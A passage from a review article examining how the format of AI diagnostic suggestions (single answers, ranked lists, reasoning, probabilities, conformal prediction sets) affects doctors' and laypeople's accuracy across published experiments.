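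The list group trailed the reasoning group by 9.7 points. Between 7 and 8 of those points came from cases where the list included the right diagnosis but radiologists did not give it, and only about 2 came from cases where the list omitted it. All these estimates rest on case counts inferred from percentages, but they suggest that the main difficulty was choosing among the listed diagnoses.

### Eight cases with the same advice

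Another analysis kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. The sentence reporting the results is garbled and gives two different scores for the single-diagnosis group. The most natural reading is that accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with one diagnosis, 95.8% with five and 94.0% with reasoning. Eight cases would produce these percentages if the correct answers numbered 149 of 192, 172 of 192, 230 of 240 and 173 of 184, respectively.

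The list group made only ten errors in these eight cases, so the list is unlikely to have misled them in any case. GPT-4 was therefore almost certainly right in all eight. When every group had the same correct diagnosis, radiologists with the list did as well as those with reasoning, and at least as well as those with a single diagnosis. Spitzer's team found no significant benefit from reasoning in these cases.

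The results for the other 12 cases can be calculated from the overall differences by subtraction. The table shows differences from no AI in percentage points.

| Format | Eight cases with the same right advice | The other 12 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | +12 | 0 |
| Five diagnoses | +18 | −8 |
| Reasoning | +16 | +9 |

In the 12 cases where the formats differed, radiologists with the list seem to have done worse than those with no AI. The list contained the right diagnosis in eight of the 12, but by the case counts above, radiologists gave it only about 70% of the time. The numbers are small and lack confidence intervals, and the cases were not randomly selected. Still, the results suggest that a list does little harm when the model is clearly right but hinders radiologists when it isn't.

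This result is a problem for lists, because the usual reason for showing one is that the model is uncertain. The list's average gain of 2.5 points over no AI may combine a strong benefit in easier cases with a loss in harder ones. The eight cases were indeed easier than the rest for radiologists working without AI.

### Adjusting for the radiologists, the time and the length

With only 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, one group could have been more skilled than another by chance. Dropouts could also have unbalanced the groups, since more than a quarter of those who agreed to take part did not finish. Spitzer's team therefore adjusted for experience, expertise, computer skills and previous use of medical AI. This raised the estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning, compared with no AI, from 12.2 to 15.1 points.

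Spitzer's team write that, after adjustment, the reasoning group was 7.0 points ahead of the single-diagnosis group and 3.9 ahead of the list group, and that neither lead was statistically significant. This is hard to believe, because it would mean the adjustment raised the list group's lead over the group without AI from 2.5 to 11.2 points. The figures make more sense if 7.0 is the single-diagnosis group's lead over the group without AI and 3.9 is the list group's. In that case, the adjustment changed little, and the list group remained about 3 points behind the single-diagnosis group.

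A second analysis adjusted for the time radiologists spent, the length of GPT-4's output and how much the radiologists typed. After this adjustment, accuracy was 4.6 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with no AI, and 4.8 points lower with the list of five diagnoses. Both differences were statistically significant. This is the paper's least favourable result for lists, but also one of its least reliable. Every radiologist in a group saw the same 20 outputs, so average output length differed only between groups, which provides little information for separating the effect of length from that of format. The format also affects time and typing. If a list harms accuracy by using up attention, adjusting for time removes part of the effect the experiment set out to measure.

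The list and the reasoning had very different effects even though they were about equally long, at 209 and 189 words, so length does not explain the main result. Length may have contributed to the difference between the list and the single diagnosis, which was less than a third as long. The experiment did not include a bare list of five disease names, like those that many other programs display, which would take seconds to read.

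It is also unclear how strictly the team marked the list group's answers. The caption to the chart of radiologists' accuracy mentions top-5 scoring for the list, which makes sense for GPT-4's output but not for a radiologist who types a single diagnosis. If the team marked this group more leniently, its true accuracy would be lower than the published figure.

### Does a list look complete?

Spitzer's team suggest that a list narrows the search, because a radiologist who sees five diseases may choose among them without considering others. A single diagnosis doesn't imply that it covers every possibility, so a radiologist who doubts it has to think of alternatives. LMU University Hospital, where several of the researchers work, similarly wrote in *Medical diagnoses* (2026) that a list can give the impression of covering "the entire diagnostic space", which may discourage doctors from looking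 further in rare or complex cases.

For support, the team cite a classic experiment by the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how the researchers showed students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch would cause. The full tree had six named branches, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh for all other problems. Other students saw trees with three of the named branches missing.

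Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other", and 46.8% under "other", ignition, starting and mischief combined. Students whose tree lacked the last three branches should therefore have put about 47% under "other", but they put only about twice 7.8% there and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches.

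The mechanics' results make it less likely that expertise alone would protect a radiologist. The experiment shows that people overlook what a list leaves out, which supports part of the argument made by Spitzer's team. But the team also say that the effect grows with the number of options, so that five diagnoses create a stronger illusion of completeness than fewer would. The comparison between full and pruned trees does not establish this, because the people who went wrong were those who saw the shorter list. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to a tree had only small effects.

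The tasks also differ. The students divided up percentages, and the "other" branch was an explicit reminder that causes were missing. Radiologists name one disease, and GPT-4's list had no "something else" entry.

Later work helps to explain why people underestimate missing causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possibilities:

- people don't think of causes that they can't see (availability);
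- they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity);
- they assume that a credible tree would include whatever is important (credibility).

Availability was the main cause, ambiguity contributed, and credibility explained none of the effect. If the same holds for radiologists, a warning that the list may be incomplete would not help much, because the missing disease never comes to mind. Having radiologists write down their own ideas before they see the list might work better.

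Spitzer's experiment did not directly test whether the list narrowed the diagnoses radiologists considered. The researchers did not ask how complete the list seemed, or report how often each group named a disease that GPT-4 had not mentioned. Narrowing can reduce accuracy only when the list omits the right diagnosis, as it did in four of the 20 cases. It cannot explain why radiologists failed to choose a right diagnosis that was on the list.

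The team's other explanation is that the list lacked reasons, but they describe its format inconsistently. In presenting the experiment, they describe the diagnoses as "each with a short justification". In the discussion, they describe a fixed list of options "without explicit justification". The example about the woman with melanoma fits the first description, since it gives reasons for and against every disease. The contrast therefore seems to be between one developed argument and five brief ones. No group saw a list with step-by-step reasoning for each entry, or a list with no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the number of diagnoses or the depth of the reasoning made the difference.

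### Reasoning can also persuade

If the 12.2-point gain came from the reasoning, a developer might do better to explain one answer well than to add four more. But explanations help radiologists only if correct ones convince them more often than incorrect ones. Spitzer's team acknowledge that an LLM's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Radiologists can still check that reasoning against the scan, but it isn't evidence that the LLM reached its answer carefully.

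The August 2026 study of chest imaging by Jiyoung Song and colleagues examined this risk in more detail. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the ten readers first assessed the cases alone, then again with suggestions from one of two LLM set-ups assigned at random. GPT-5, given clinical information and radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o, given the same clinical information and the images instead of the descriptions, was right in 27%. Readers chose from multiple-choice options, so they saw several alternatives whatever the LLM suggested.

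The researchers scored the quality of each explanation. AuntMinnie reports that better explanations lowered the odds of readers rejecting a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but raised the odds of them accepting a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, a diabetic patient had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Three of five readers initially chose another diagnosis, but all five answered correctly after the LLM suggested mucormycosis with an explanation that scored full marks. In another case, a similarly fluent explanation made the wrong suggestion of synovial sarcoma convincing.

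How these ratios affect accuracy depends on how often the LLM is right. Suppose readers reject 10% of right suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones. A better explanation would change these rates to about 8% and 42%. If the LLM is right 76% of the time, readers would accept between one and two more right suggestions in every 100 cases, and about three more wrong ones. If it is right 27% of the time, they would accept at most one more right suggestion and about nine more wrong ones.

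Accepting a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy only if the reader would otherwise have found the right answer, and in difficult cases many would have chosen a different wrong diagnosis. Good explanations from a strong model could therefore raise accuracy while also increasing over-reliance, which would reconcile Song's findings with Spitzer's. GPT-4 was right in 16 of 20 cases when it set out its reasoning, so Spitzer's radiologists saw few wrong answers that could have misled them.

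Readers need expertise to tell a sound explanation from a merely fluent one. In Song's study, greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, while readers' confidence in their own judgement lowered the odds by only about a fifth. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging study, found an even stronger link with training. The odds of following a wrong estimate were 0.09 times as high among advanced residents as among beginners. Advanced residents also gave wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 1, while beginners gave them 3.

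In Song's study, the LLM's own confidence was the strongest predictor of whether the reader and the LLM worked together successfully, with an odds ratio of 3.82, though the link was weaker among experts. Spitzer's list did not include this confidence. A ranked list that showed the model's confidence in each diagnosis might have helped radiologists judge when to trust the first and when to consider the second, provided that the confidence was accurate.

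## Lists of options given to other doctors

Spitzer's radiologists saw five ranked diagnoses but not the model's confidence in each. Dermatologists have used a fuller display that gives a percentage for every disease. Experiments with other doctors have tested how strongly a wrong list misleads them, whether a list works better before or after they form an opinion, and whether extra options discourage them from making a change. Most of these doctors worked from case histories instead of scans, which limits how far the results apply to radiology.

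### Probabilities, a malignancy score and similar images

Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler compared ways of showing one model's output in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). The model was a neural network that sorts magnified images of pigmented skin lesions into seven categories, three malignant and four benign. The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and 169 were board-certified dermatologists. They diagnosed images in batches of 28, four from each category, first alone and then with one of four kinds of support.

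| Support | What the participant saw | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven probabilities | The network's percentage for each category | 4.6 seconds | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| Malignancy score | One percentage, the chance that the lesion was malignant | 5.2 seconds | No improvement |
| Similar images | The four most similar known cases in each category | 16.5 seconds | No improvement |
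| Earlier votes | How often earlier human raters had chosen each category | 4.5 seconds | Rose |

The malignancy score is a single number that does not name a disease. A low score doesn't help a doctor decide between a mole and a benign keratosis, because both are harmless. The result therefore shows that the output has to suit the question. The study did not test whether seven answers are better than one, because no group saw only the network's most likely diagnosis.

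That simpler display might have produced much of the gain. When participants changed their diagnosis, they almost always switched to the disease the network ranked first. Their final accuracy of 77.0% was also close to the network's average of 77.7% across the seven categories.

The lower-ranked diseases mattered mainly to participants who disagreed with the network. Those who kept their own diagnosis had typically chosen the disease the network ranked second or third. Participants were more likely to switch when the network gave its first choice a much higher percentage than their diagnosis. A single answer with a confidence score would not have shown them that their diagnosis was a close second.

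Less experienced participants gained more. Experts gained only when they had been unsure of their first diagnosis, which the researchers inferred from slow answers.

Tschandl's team then tested misleading output on 155 participants. For some images, they rearranged the percentages so that a randomly chosen wrong disease came first. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5% with the network's real output and fell by 6.3% with the altered output. Participants at every level of experience were vulnerable to the misleading output.

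In these cases, the screen still showed the right disease, but with a lower percentage. In the team accuracy formula, coverage (c) stayed at 100%, and the loss came entirely from s, the chance of choosing the right answer when it is displayed. Dratsch had suggested showing the probability of every possible output to protect against automation bias in mammography. For skin lesions, this display did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but no group saw the wrong disease alone for comparison.

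These results should apply to radiology better than most in this section, because the participants were classifying images. But they spent only a few seconds on each image, and every lesion belonged to one of the seven categories. Radiologists usually take longer and face a much wider range of diseases.

A later experiment used the same kind of display with a newer model, PanDerm. According to *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), the accuracy of 41 clinicians rose from 69% to 80% when they saw its probabilities for seven kinds of lesion. The least skilled gained 17% and the most skilled 6%. PanDerm alone scored 81%, so with its help the clinicians were again about as accurate as the model. As in the earlier experiment, no group saw just one diagnosis from the model.

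### How strongly a wrong list misleads

Spitzer's results leave open how many radiologists would have given the list's wrong diagnoses without seeing it.

In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) studied 22 Japanese physicians, from interns to senior doctors. Each read 16 written cases and had two minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Half of the physicians also saw a list of ten diagnoses suggested by an AI system for each case. The researchers chose the cases so that the list contained the right diagnosis in eight and omitted it in the other eight.

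The table gives the share of the physicians' diagnoses that matched any of the ten on the AI's list.

| Cases | Physicians who saw the list | Physicians who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 70.9% |
| Right diagnosis missing from the list | 56.1% | 39.9% |
| All 16 | 70.2% | 55.1% |

When physicians had not seen a wrong list, about 40% of their diagnoses still matched it. Seeing the list raised that share by 16 percentage points. Simply counting matches would therefore have greatly exaggerated the list's influence, and the same is probably true of the figures for Spitzer's radiologists.

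Physicians who saw the AI's lists matched the good ones about 30 percentage points more often than the bad ones, but the gap was the same size among physicians who saw no lists. The gap therefore probably arose because, when the AI was right, physicians tended to think of the same diseases unaided. Harada's team instead take the gap as evidence that the physicians who saw the lists could tell good ones from bad ones to some degree.

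A better test is how far the list shifted the physicians' answers. Good lists raised the share of diagnoses that matched the list by 13 percentage points and bad lists raised it by 16, but good lists had less room to do so because most diagnoses would have matched anyway. Nearly half of the diagnoses that would otherwise have been off the list moved onto it when it was good, compared with about a quarter when it was bad. This suggests that the physicians could recognise a bad list to some extent, but not nearly well enough to ignore it.

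The list influenced the physicians' second and third choices more than their first. It raised matches from 70% to 80% for first choices and from 43% to 62% for third choices. A radiologist who has to commit to one diagnosis may therefore be less affected than one who writes a differential.

The difference was largest among interns, whose diagnoses matched 79% of the time when they saw the list and 53% when they did not. For senior doctors, the figures were 64% and 56%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Seeing the list made a difference of 23 percentage points among physicians who said they trusted the AI and 6 points among those who did not.

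These comparisons are less certain than they look because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and their tests treated 975 diagnoses from only 22 people as independent. The lists were also wrong half the time, which is worse than in most of the radiology studies. Radiologists using better software would see bad lists less often, but they might find them just as hard to ignore.

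### Doctors who scored below the model

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* that doctors shown a model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one less often than the model did. Accepting every suggestion should have let them at least match the model.

Twenty internists diagnosed 302 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2013 and 2023. Two doctors read each case, and both began by listing three to ten diagnoses unaided. One then revised the list with search engines and medical references. The other used AMIE, a medical LLM, and could also search. Google built AMIE on PaLM 2, a 2023 model that is now obsolete.

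| Who made the list | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Compared with search, AMIE mainly helped doctors by broadening their lists of possible diagnoses. The lists included the right diagnosis more often, but the doctors' first choice hardly improved.

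Doctors using AMIE added the right diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. Those using search added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. These counts imply that the right diagnosis was on about 31% of the unaided lists in the AMIE group and 36% in the search group. AMIE therefore raised the share by about 21 percentage points and search by about 8, though the AMIE group had slightly more room to improve.

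The doctors could have copied all ten of AMIE's suggestions, but their lists contained the right diagnosis 7 percentage points less often than AMIE's did. When the researchers cut AMIE's lists to the length of the doctors' lists, AMIE's still contained the right diagnosis about 59% of the time, so the difference in length does not explain the gap.

Interviews with the doctors pointed to three possible reasons:

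- They tended to stick to the diagnoses they had written down before using AMIE.
- Their follow-up questions sometimes led AMIE towards wrong conclusions.
- AMIE did not tell them when it was unsure, which made it harder to know when to trust it.

McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that their doctors may have left out more correct suggestions because they had to write their own lists first. Radiology trainees in the brain tumour study also recorded their own diagnoses first and left out correct suggestions. McDuff's doctors were general internists who were often working outside their main field, so their results are probably a better guide to radiology residents than to specialists, who have less to gain from a broader list.

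### Before or after the first impression

If doctors cling to their first ideas, it might help to show them suggestions before they have any. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tested this with 297 family doctors (GPs) in England. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness, and could ask for more information about symptoms, examinations and tests.

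One group worked without support and made the right diagnosis 63% of the time. A second group read a list of possible diagnoses before requesting any information, and was right 69% of the time. A third group saw a list only after entering a diagnosis, which they could then change. They were right 65% of the time.

The gain was statistically significant with the early list but not with the late list. This does not prove that early lists work better, because the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap (66% to 73% and 62% to 70%). The lists also differed in content, since the late list left out diseases that the GP's questions had already ruled out.

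The early lists contained 17 diseases on average, in random order, and always included the right one. GPs who saw them still got 31% of the diagnoses wrong. Longer lists can't fix errors of this kind, because the right disease was already listed.

Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, tested this approach again in more realistic conditions. In a mock surgery, 34 GPs saw six actors playing patients. On another day, they saw six more, using software that displayed a list of possible diagnoses as soon as they entered the reason for the visit. They diagnosed 49.5% of cases correctly without the software and 58.3% with it. Consultations were not significantly longer with the software, and the GPs did not order significantly more tests.

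The list may not explain all of the improvement in accuracy. The software also encouraged GPs to record symptoms during the consultation, and they entered about 12 items per patient with it, compared with fewer than two without it. They always used the software on the second day, so practice could also have helped, although their accuracy did not improve significantly during either day.

Three online experiments published in 2022 examined why early lists help. The theory was that a list makes doctors less sure of their first diagnosis, so they gather more information and judge it more fairly. English family doctors read a short case, gave a first diagnosis and rated their certainty. In some cases, they then saw a list of other possible diagnoses.

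In the first experiment, 194 doctors received further, ambiguous information about each patient. Their certainty fell by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale when they had seen a list and by 0.72 when they had not. They changed their diagnosis 50% of the time with a list and 47% without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The 248 doctors in the second experiment could request up to seven more facts, which the researchers had designed to favour no diagnosis. Doctors did not request significantly more facts after seeing a list. They also rated the facts as slightly more supportive of their first diagnosis, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

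One explanation is that doctors felt reassured when they found their own diagnosis on the list. To test this, the researchers removed the most likely diagnosis, which most doctors had already given, from the list in the third experiment. Doctors who saw this list changed their minds more often than those whose list included that diagnosis, but not significantly more often than those with no list. The evidence for reassurance is weak because the researchers recruited this group separately instead of assigning doctors to the lists at random.

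The doctors in these experiments had already committed to a diagnosis before they saw a list, as with Kostopoulou's late support, so the results do not refute the benefit of early lists. The clearest pattern in all three experiments was that doctors who were more certain at the start were less likely to change their diagnosis, whether or not they saw a list.

Kostopoulou's results favour showing suggestions first, whereas Strigini and colleagues favoured having radiologists read unaided first. The GP experiments can't settle this, because the 2014 lists always contained the right disease. A wrong list might do more harm if the doctor sees it early. Most of Harada's interns said they consulted the list before thinking of their own diagnoses. The list influenced interns more than any other group, though their inexperience may also explain this.

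The tasks also differ. A GP can use an early list to decide what to ask the patient, while a radiologist can use one to decide where to look on a CT scan with hundreds of slices. The list may be less useful to a radiologist reading a single X-ray.

### Choice overload

Choice overload occurs when extra options make a decision so difficult that people avoid it or keep to the default. The best-known evidence in medicine is *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives* (Redelmeier and Shafir, 1995). Redelmeier and Shafir sent 287 Canadian family physicians a description of a patient with hip osteoarthritis. Some physicians decided whether to prescribe one particular drug, while others could prescribe either of two similar drugs or neither.

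In Redelmeier and Shafir's study, 72% of physicians prescribed a drug when they were offered one, but 53% did when they were offered two. The second drug should not have made prescribing nothing more attractive, since a physician who disliked it could still choose the first. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that the difficulty of choosing between similar drugs led some physicians to prescribe neither. They found similar effects among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about artery surgery, and among politicians deciding about hospital closures. According to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*, they cautioned that such psychological factors are "often mild and by no means rampant" in medical decisions.

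*Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias* (Roswarski and Murray, 2006) repeated the hip scenario with 192 American physicians and, unlike the original study, found no overall difference. Physicians who did not supervise medical students put off the decision more often when there were two drugs (63% against 33%), while supervisors did not. The subgroups were small, so this is weak evidence that teaching protects physicians from this bias.

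In the largest test, a 2025 trial reported in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues randomly assigned 402 American primary care physicians to see either one alternative to the current plan or several. In one scenario, about a patient with a hip problem, the current plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon, and the alternative was to start an anti-inflammatory drug as well. In the other, a patient with back pain wanted more of an opioid. When the physician began to order it, an alert suggested one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead.

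| Experiment | Chose a drug when offered one | Chose a drug when offered more |
|---|---|---|
| Hip pain, 1995 | 72% | 53% |
| Hip pain, 2006 | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| Hip pain, 2025 | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain, 2025 (a drug instead of the opioid) | 30.5% | 56.4% |

Across both 2025 scenarios, physicians favoured an alternative in 44% of decisions when there was one and 62% when there were two or more, the opposite of choice overload. In the back pain scenario, the share was 55% with two alternatives, 59% with three and 55% with four, so there was no clear increase beyond two. Each of these subgroups had fewer than 70 physicians, too few to rule out a modest effect.

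Random choice could explain part of the increase. A physician choosing at random would leave the current plan half the time with one alternative, two thirds of the time with two, and four fifths of the time with four. But the rate did not rise further beyond two alternatives, which suggests that random choice was not the main cause. The trial also excluded physicians who rushed or failed attention checks.

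The trial's results apply only partly to diagnosis. Altinger's team chose drugs with similar benefits and risks and told physicians that there was no single right answer, so a physician could switch to any of them without making a mistake. A lesion usually has one correct diagnosis, so a radiologist who abandons a correct first impression for another option on a list makes an error. The trial suggests that seeing several options can make doctors more willing to change their minds, but this improves diagnosis only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

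How a menu groups its options can also influence doctors. Altinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which physicians were 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive treatment when the menu grouped aggressive treatments on one line and listed the preferred treatments individually. Lists of diagnoses might have a similar effect. If software lists three kinds of lymphoma separately but puts all infections on one line, radiologists may take lymphoma more seriously than the model's probabilities justify.

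## Lists that grow when the model is unsure: experiments with conformal prediction sets

Spitzer's radiologists saw five diagnoses for every patient, however certain GPT-4's first diagnosis was. Conformal prediction sets vary in length, and a short one suggests that the model is fairly sure. Researchers have built such sets for radiology images and reports, but the experiments described here, from 2022 to 2024, mostly tested them on laypeople who sorted everyday photographs or short texts.

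### How the method chooses the length

Conformal prediction works with any model that gives a probability to each possible label. The designers need some calibration cases, which the model did not see in training and whose right labels they know. They also choose an error rate, α, which is 0.1 if they want 90% coverage. The simplest version then has three steps:

1. For each of the n calibration cases, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true label from 1. The result is the case's score, and a high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
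2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ is the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
3. For a new case, calculate the same score for every possible label, and show each label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.88. The display then shows every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. If the model gives four diseases probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.07, the radiologist sees the first three. If it gives the first disease 0.93, the radiologist sees only that one.

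This simple rule can also produce an empty set. If the model spread its probability evenly over ten diseases, each would get 0.10 and none would appear, even though the model would be very uncertain. Designers can avoid this by always showing the most likely label.

If a new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, the score of its true label is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked together. The set contains the true label whenever that score lands in the first 90, so the chance is 90 in 100. This holds even for a poor model, but its sets are longer because it gives low probabilities to many true labels, which raises the threshold.

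The three experiments that compared sets with other displays used a refinement called regularized adaptive prediction sets. This method scores each label by adding up the probabilities of the labels ranked above it, plus a penalty if the label is far down the ranking. The penalty keeps the sets short. The threshold works the same way.

### An average over patients

The 90% is an average over similar cases, not a guarantee for each patient. In an invented example, the sets contain the right diagnosis for 97% of routine cases but only 62% of difficult ones. If four in five cases are routine, overall coverage is still 90%. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, warn that the guarantee may not hold for subgroups such as cases with large sets. A radiologist who sees a large set therefore can't assume it has a 90% chance of containing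 this patient's diagnosis.

The guarantee also averages over the calibration cases the designers might have drawn. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, give a formula for how much coverage varies with the draw. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so roughly one hospital in 20 would have true coverage below 85%. With 1,000 cases, it falls to about 1 point.

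New patients must also resemble the calibration cases. If a hospital changes scanners or starts seeing a different mix of diseases, the argument about the 100 positions no longer applies.

In the formula for team accuracy, c is the probability that the set includes the right label. Conformal prediction lets the designers choose c, but it doesn't guarantee how often the reader will be correct when the right label is shown (s) or when it is missing (r). Raising c makes the sets longer, which may lower s.

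### More trust and the same accuracy

In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) compared prediction sets with single answers. They recruited 30 people online to classify 18 photographs from a collection with 100 categories. Half of the participants saw the model's most likely label for each photograph, and the other half saw a set of labels designed to include the correct one 90% of the time.

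| Measure | Single answer | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs for which the display contained the right label | 12 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Participants' accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| Rated usefulness (1 to 10) | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Rated trust in the model (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 8.0 |

The differences in usefulness and trust were statistically significant. Babbar and colleagues also say in their abstract that teams performed better with the sets than with a single answer, but accuracy was identical. With 15 people in each group, the true difference in accuracy could be about 7 percentage points in either direction.

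The researchers had chosen photographs for which every set contained the right label, so the extra trust in the model was justified for these photographs. But participants who saw the sets still gave a wrong label about a quarter of the time. The sets raised c from 67% to 100%, and s must have fallen enough to cancel the gain. If the single-answer group accepted 95% of the model's right answers, for example, they would have needed to find the right label for only 38% of the photographs the model got wrong to reach the same accuracy. In Spitzer's study, too, the list's extra coverage and the radiologists' less reliable choices from it nearly cancelled out.

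Participants rated the sets much more useful than a single answer on the hardest third of the photographs (7.3 against 5.3), but accuracy was 66% with the sets and 64% with the single answer. On the easiest third, the sets made people more confident but not more accurate.

### Sets compared with fixed lists

Cresswell and colleagues did not include a single-answer group. They wanted to know whether a list works better when its length varies, so they compared conformal sets with lists of three labels and with no aid. Their main experiment had 450 participants, 50 for each display in each of three tasks:

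- naming household objects photographed from odd angles and shown for 0.22 seconds (20 categories);
- identifying the emotion in a comment from the website Reddit (10 categories);
- deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to, such as a company or a politician (20 categories).

The researchers designed the sets to have the same coverage as the lists of three. Participants knew how often the display contained the right label, could choose any category, and learned the right answer after each response.

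| Task | Model's first answer right | Coverage of the lists of three | Coverage of the sets | Average number of labels in a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.7 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.5 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.8 |

In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with the sets than with the lists of three or with no aid. The advantage over the lists was a moderate 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of the participants' scores. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with lists. Since the sets contained the right answer slightly less often than the lists, the gain must have come from how people used them. People picked the right emotion in at most 59% of the cases where the list contained it (55.4/94.4), and in at most 64% of the cases where the set did.

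The sets helped most when they contained only one label. A one-label set looks the same as a single answer, so showing people a single answer might have helped them just as much in those cases. In the emotion task, always copying the model's first answer would have scored about 67%, compared with the 59.1% that people achieved with the sets. People with sets also scored below the model's first answer in the name task, but above it in the object task. The experiment therefore shows that sets can help more than lists of three, but not whether they help more than a single answer.

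A follow-up with another 50 participants suggests that short sets matter. Cresswell and colleagues used a less refined version of the method in the emotion task, which raised the average set size from 2.5 to 2.8 labels, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about equally well with both versions when the sets were the same size. Accuracy fell mainly because the less refined version produced fewer sets with one label.

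The lists in this experiment also gave less information than those in most radiology studies, because participants saw neither the model's ranking nor its probabilities. When a list shows a 93% probability for the first disease, radiologists can already tell that the model's confidence is high, so the extra benefit of varying the list's length would probably be smaller.

Overall, participants chose a label from the sets about as often as the sets included the right one. In the object task, for instance, they knew that the display included the right label 94% of the time, and they chose a label from it 95% of the time with sets and 97% with lists. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that people can better judge when to trust a set because its size varies. But the similar averages do not show that people rejected the sets that lacked the right label. The sets also did not reliably save time, since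 only in the name task were people significantly faster with them than with the other displays.

### One answer, ten answers or a set

The largest study comparing conformal sets with a single answer is *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, by Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024). They asked 599 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 categories. One group had no aid, and the others saw either the model's first answer, its first ten answers, or a conformal set designed for 95% coverage. The first answer and the ten answers came with probabilities, while the labels in the conformal set were ranked but had no probabilities. Participants could also search the categories for a label that was not shown.

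The researchers distorted 12 of the 16 photographs with effects such as blur, snow and frost to make them unfamiliar to the model. They also balanced photographs that were easy for the model with ones that were hard for it. The table gives participants' accuracy for the types of photograph for which exact figures are available.

| Type of photograph | Average labels in the set | No aid | One answer | Ten answers | Set |
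|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 17 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy distorted photographs, the model's first answer was always right, so extra labels could only distract. People did 10 percentage points worse with the set than with one answer.

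On the hard photographs, the first answer was usually wrong, and the sets had a clear advantage over it. For ordinary photographs with shorter sets, the first answer was right 40% of the time and the sets contained the right label 90% of the time. People scored almost 19 points higher with these sets than with the first answer. The sets' advantage over ten answers was less certain because the uncertainty ranges overlapped. People's accuracy with the sets fell to 52.8% when the sets for hard ordinary photographs grew to about 51 labels.

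For hard distorted photographs, people did better with both shorter and longer prediction sets than with one or ten answers. But even the shorter sets averaged 30 labels, far more diagnoses than a radiologist could reasonably consider for each patient. With the longer sets, people did no better than with no aid.

Overall, participants labelled 41% of the photographs correctly with no aid, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten and 66% with sets. This small advantage for sets depends on the mix of photographs, half of which the researchers chose because they were hard for the model. In a sample of 25,000 ordinary photographs, 56% of the sets contained at most one label. In routine use, a set would therefore often look much like a single answer, and any difference in average accuracy would come from the other cases.

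These participants also did not clearly value the sets more. When asked what they would pay to use the same display again, they gave an average of $1.70 for one answer, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for a set. This gives some reason to doubt that the higher ratings in the study by Babbar and colleagues, which had 30 participants and used carefully chosen photographs, would appear elsewhere.

### When the display leaves out the right answer

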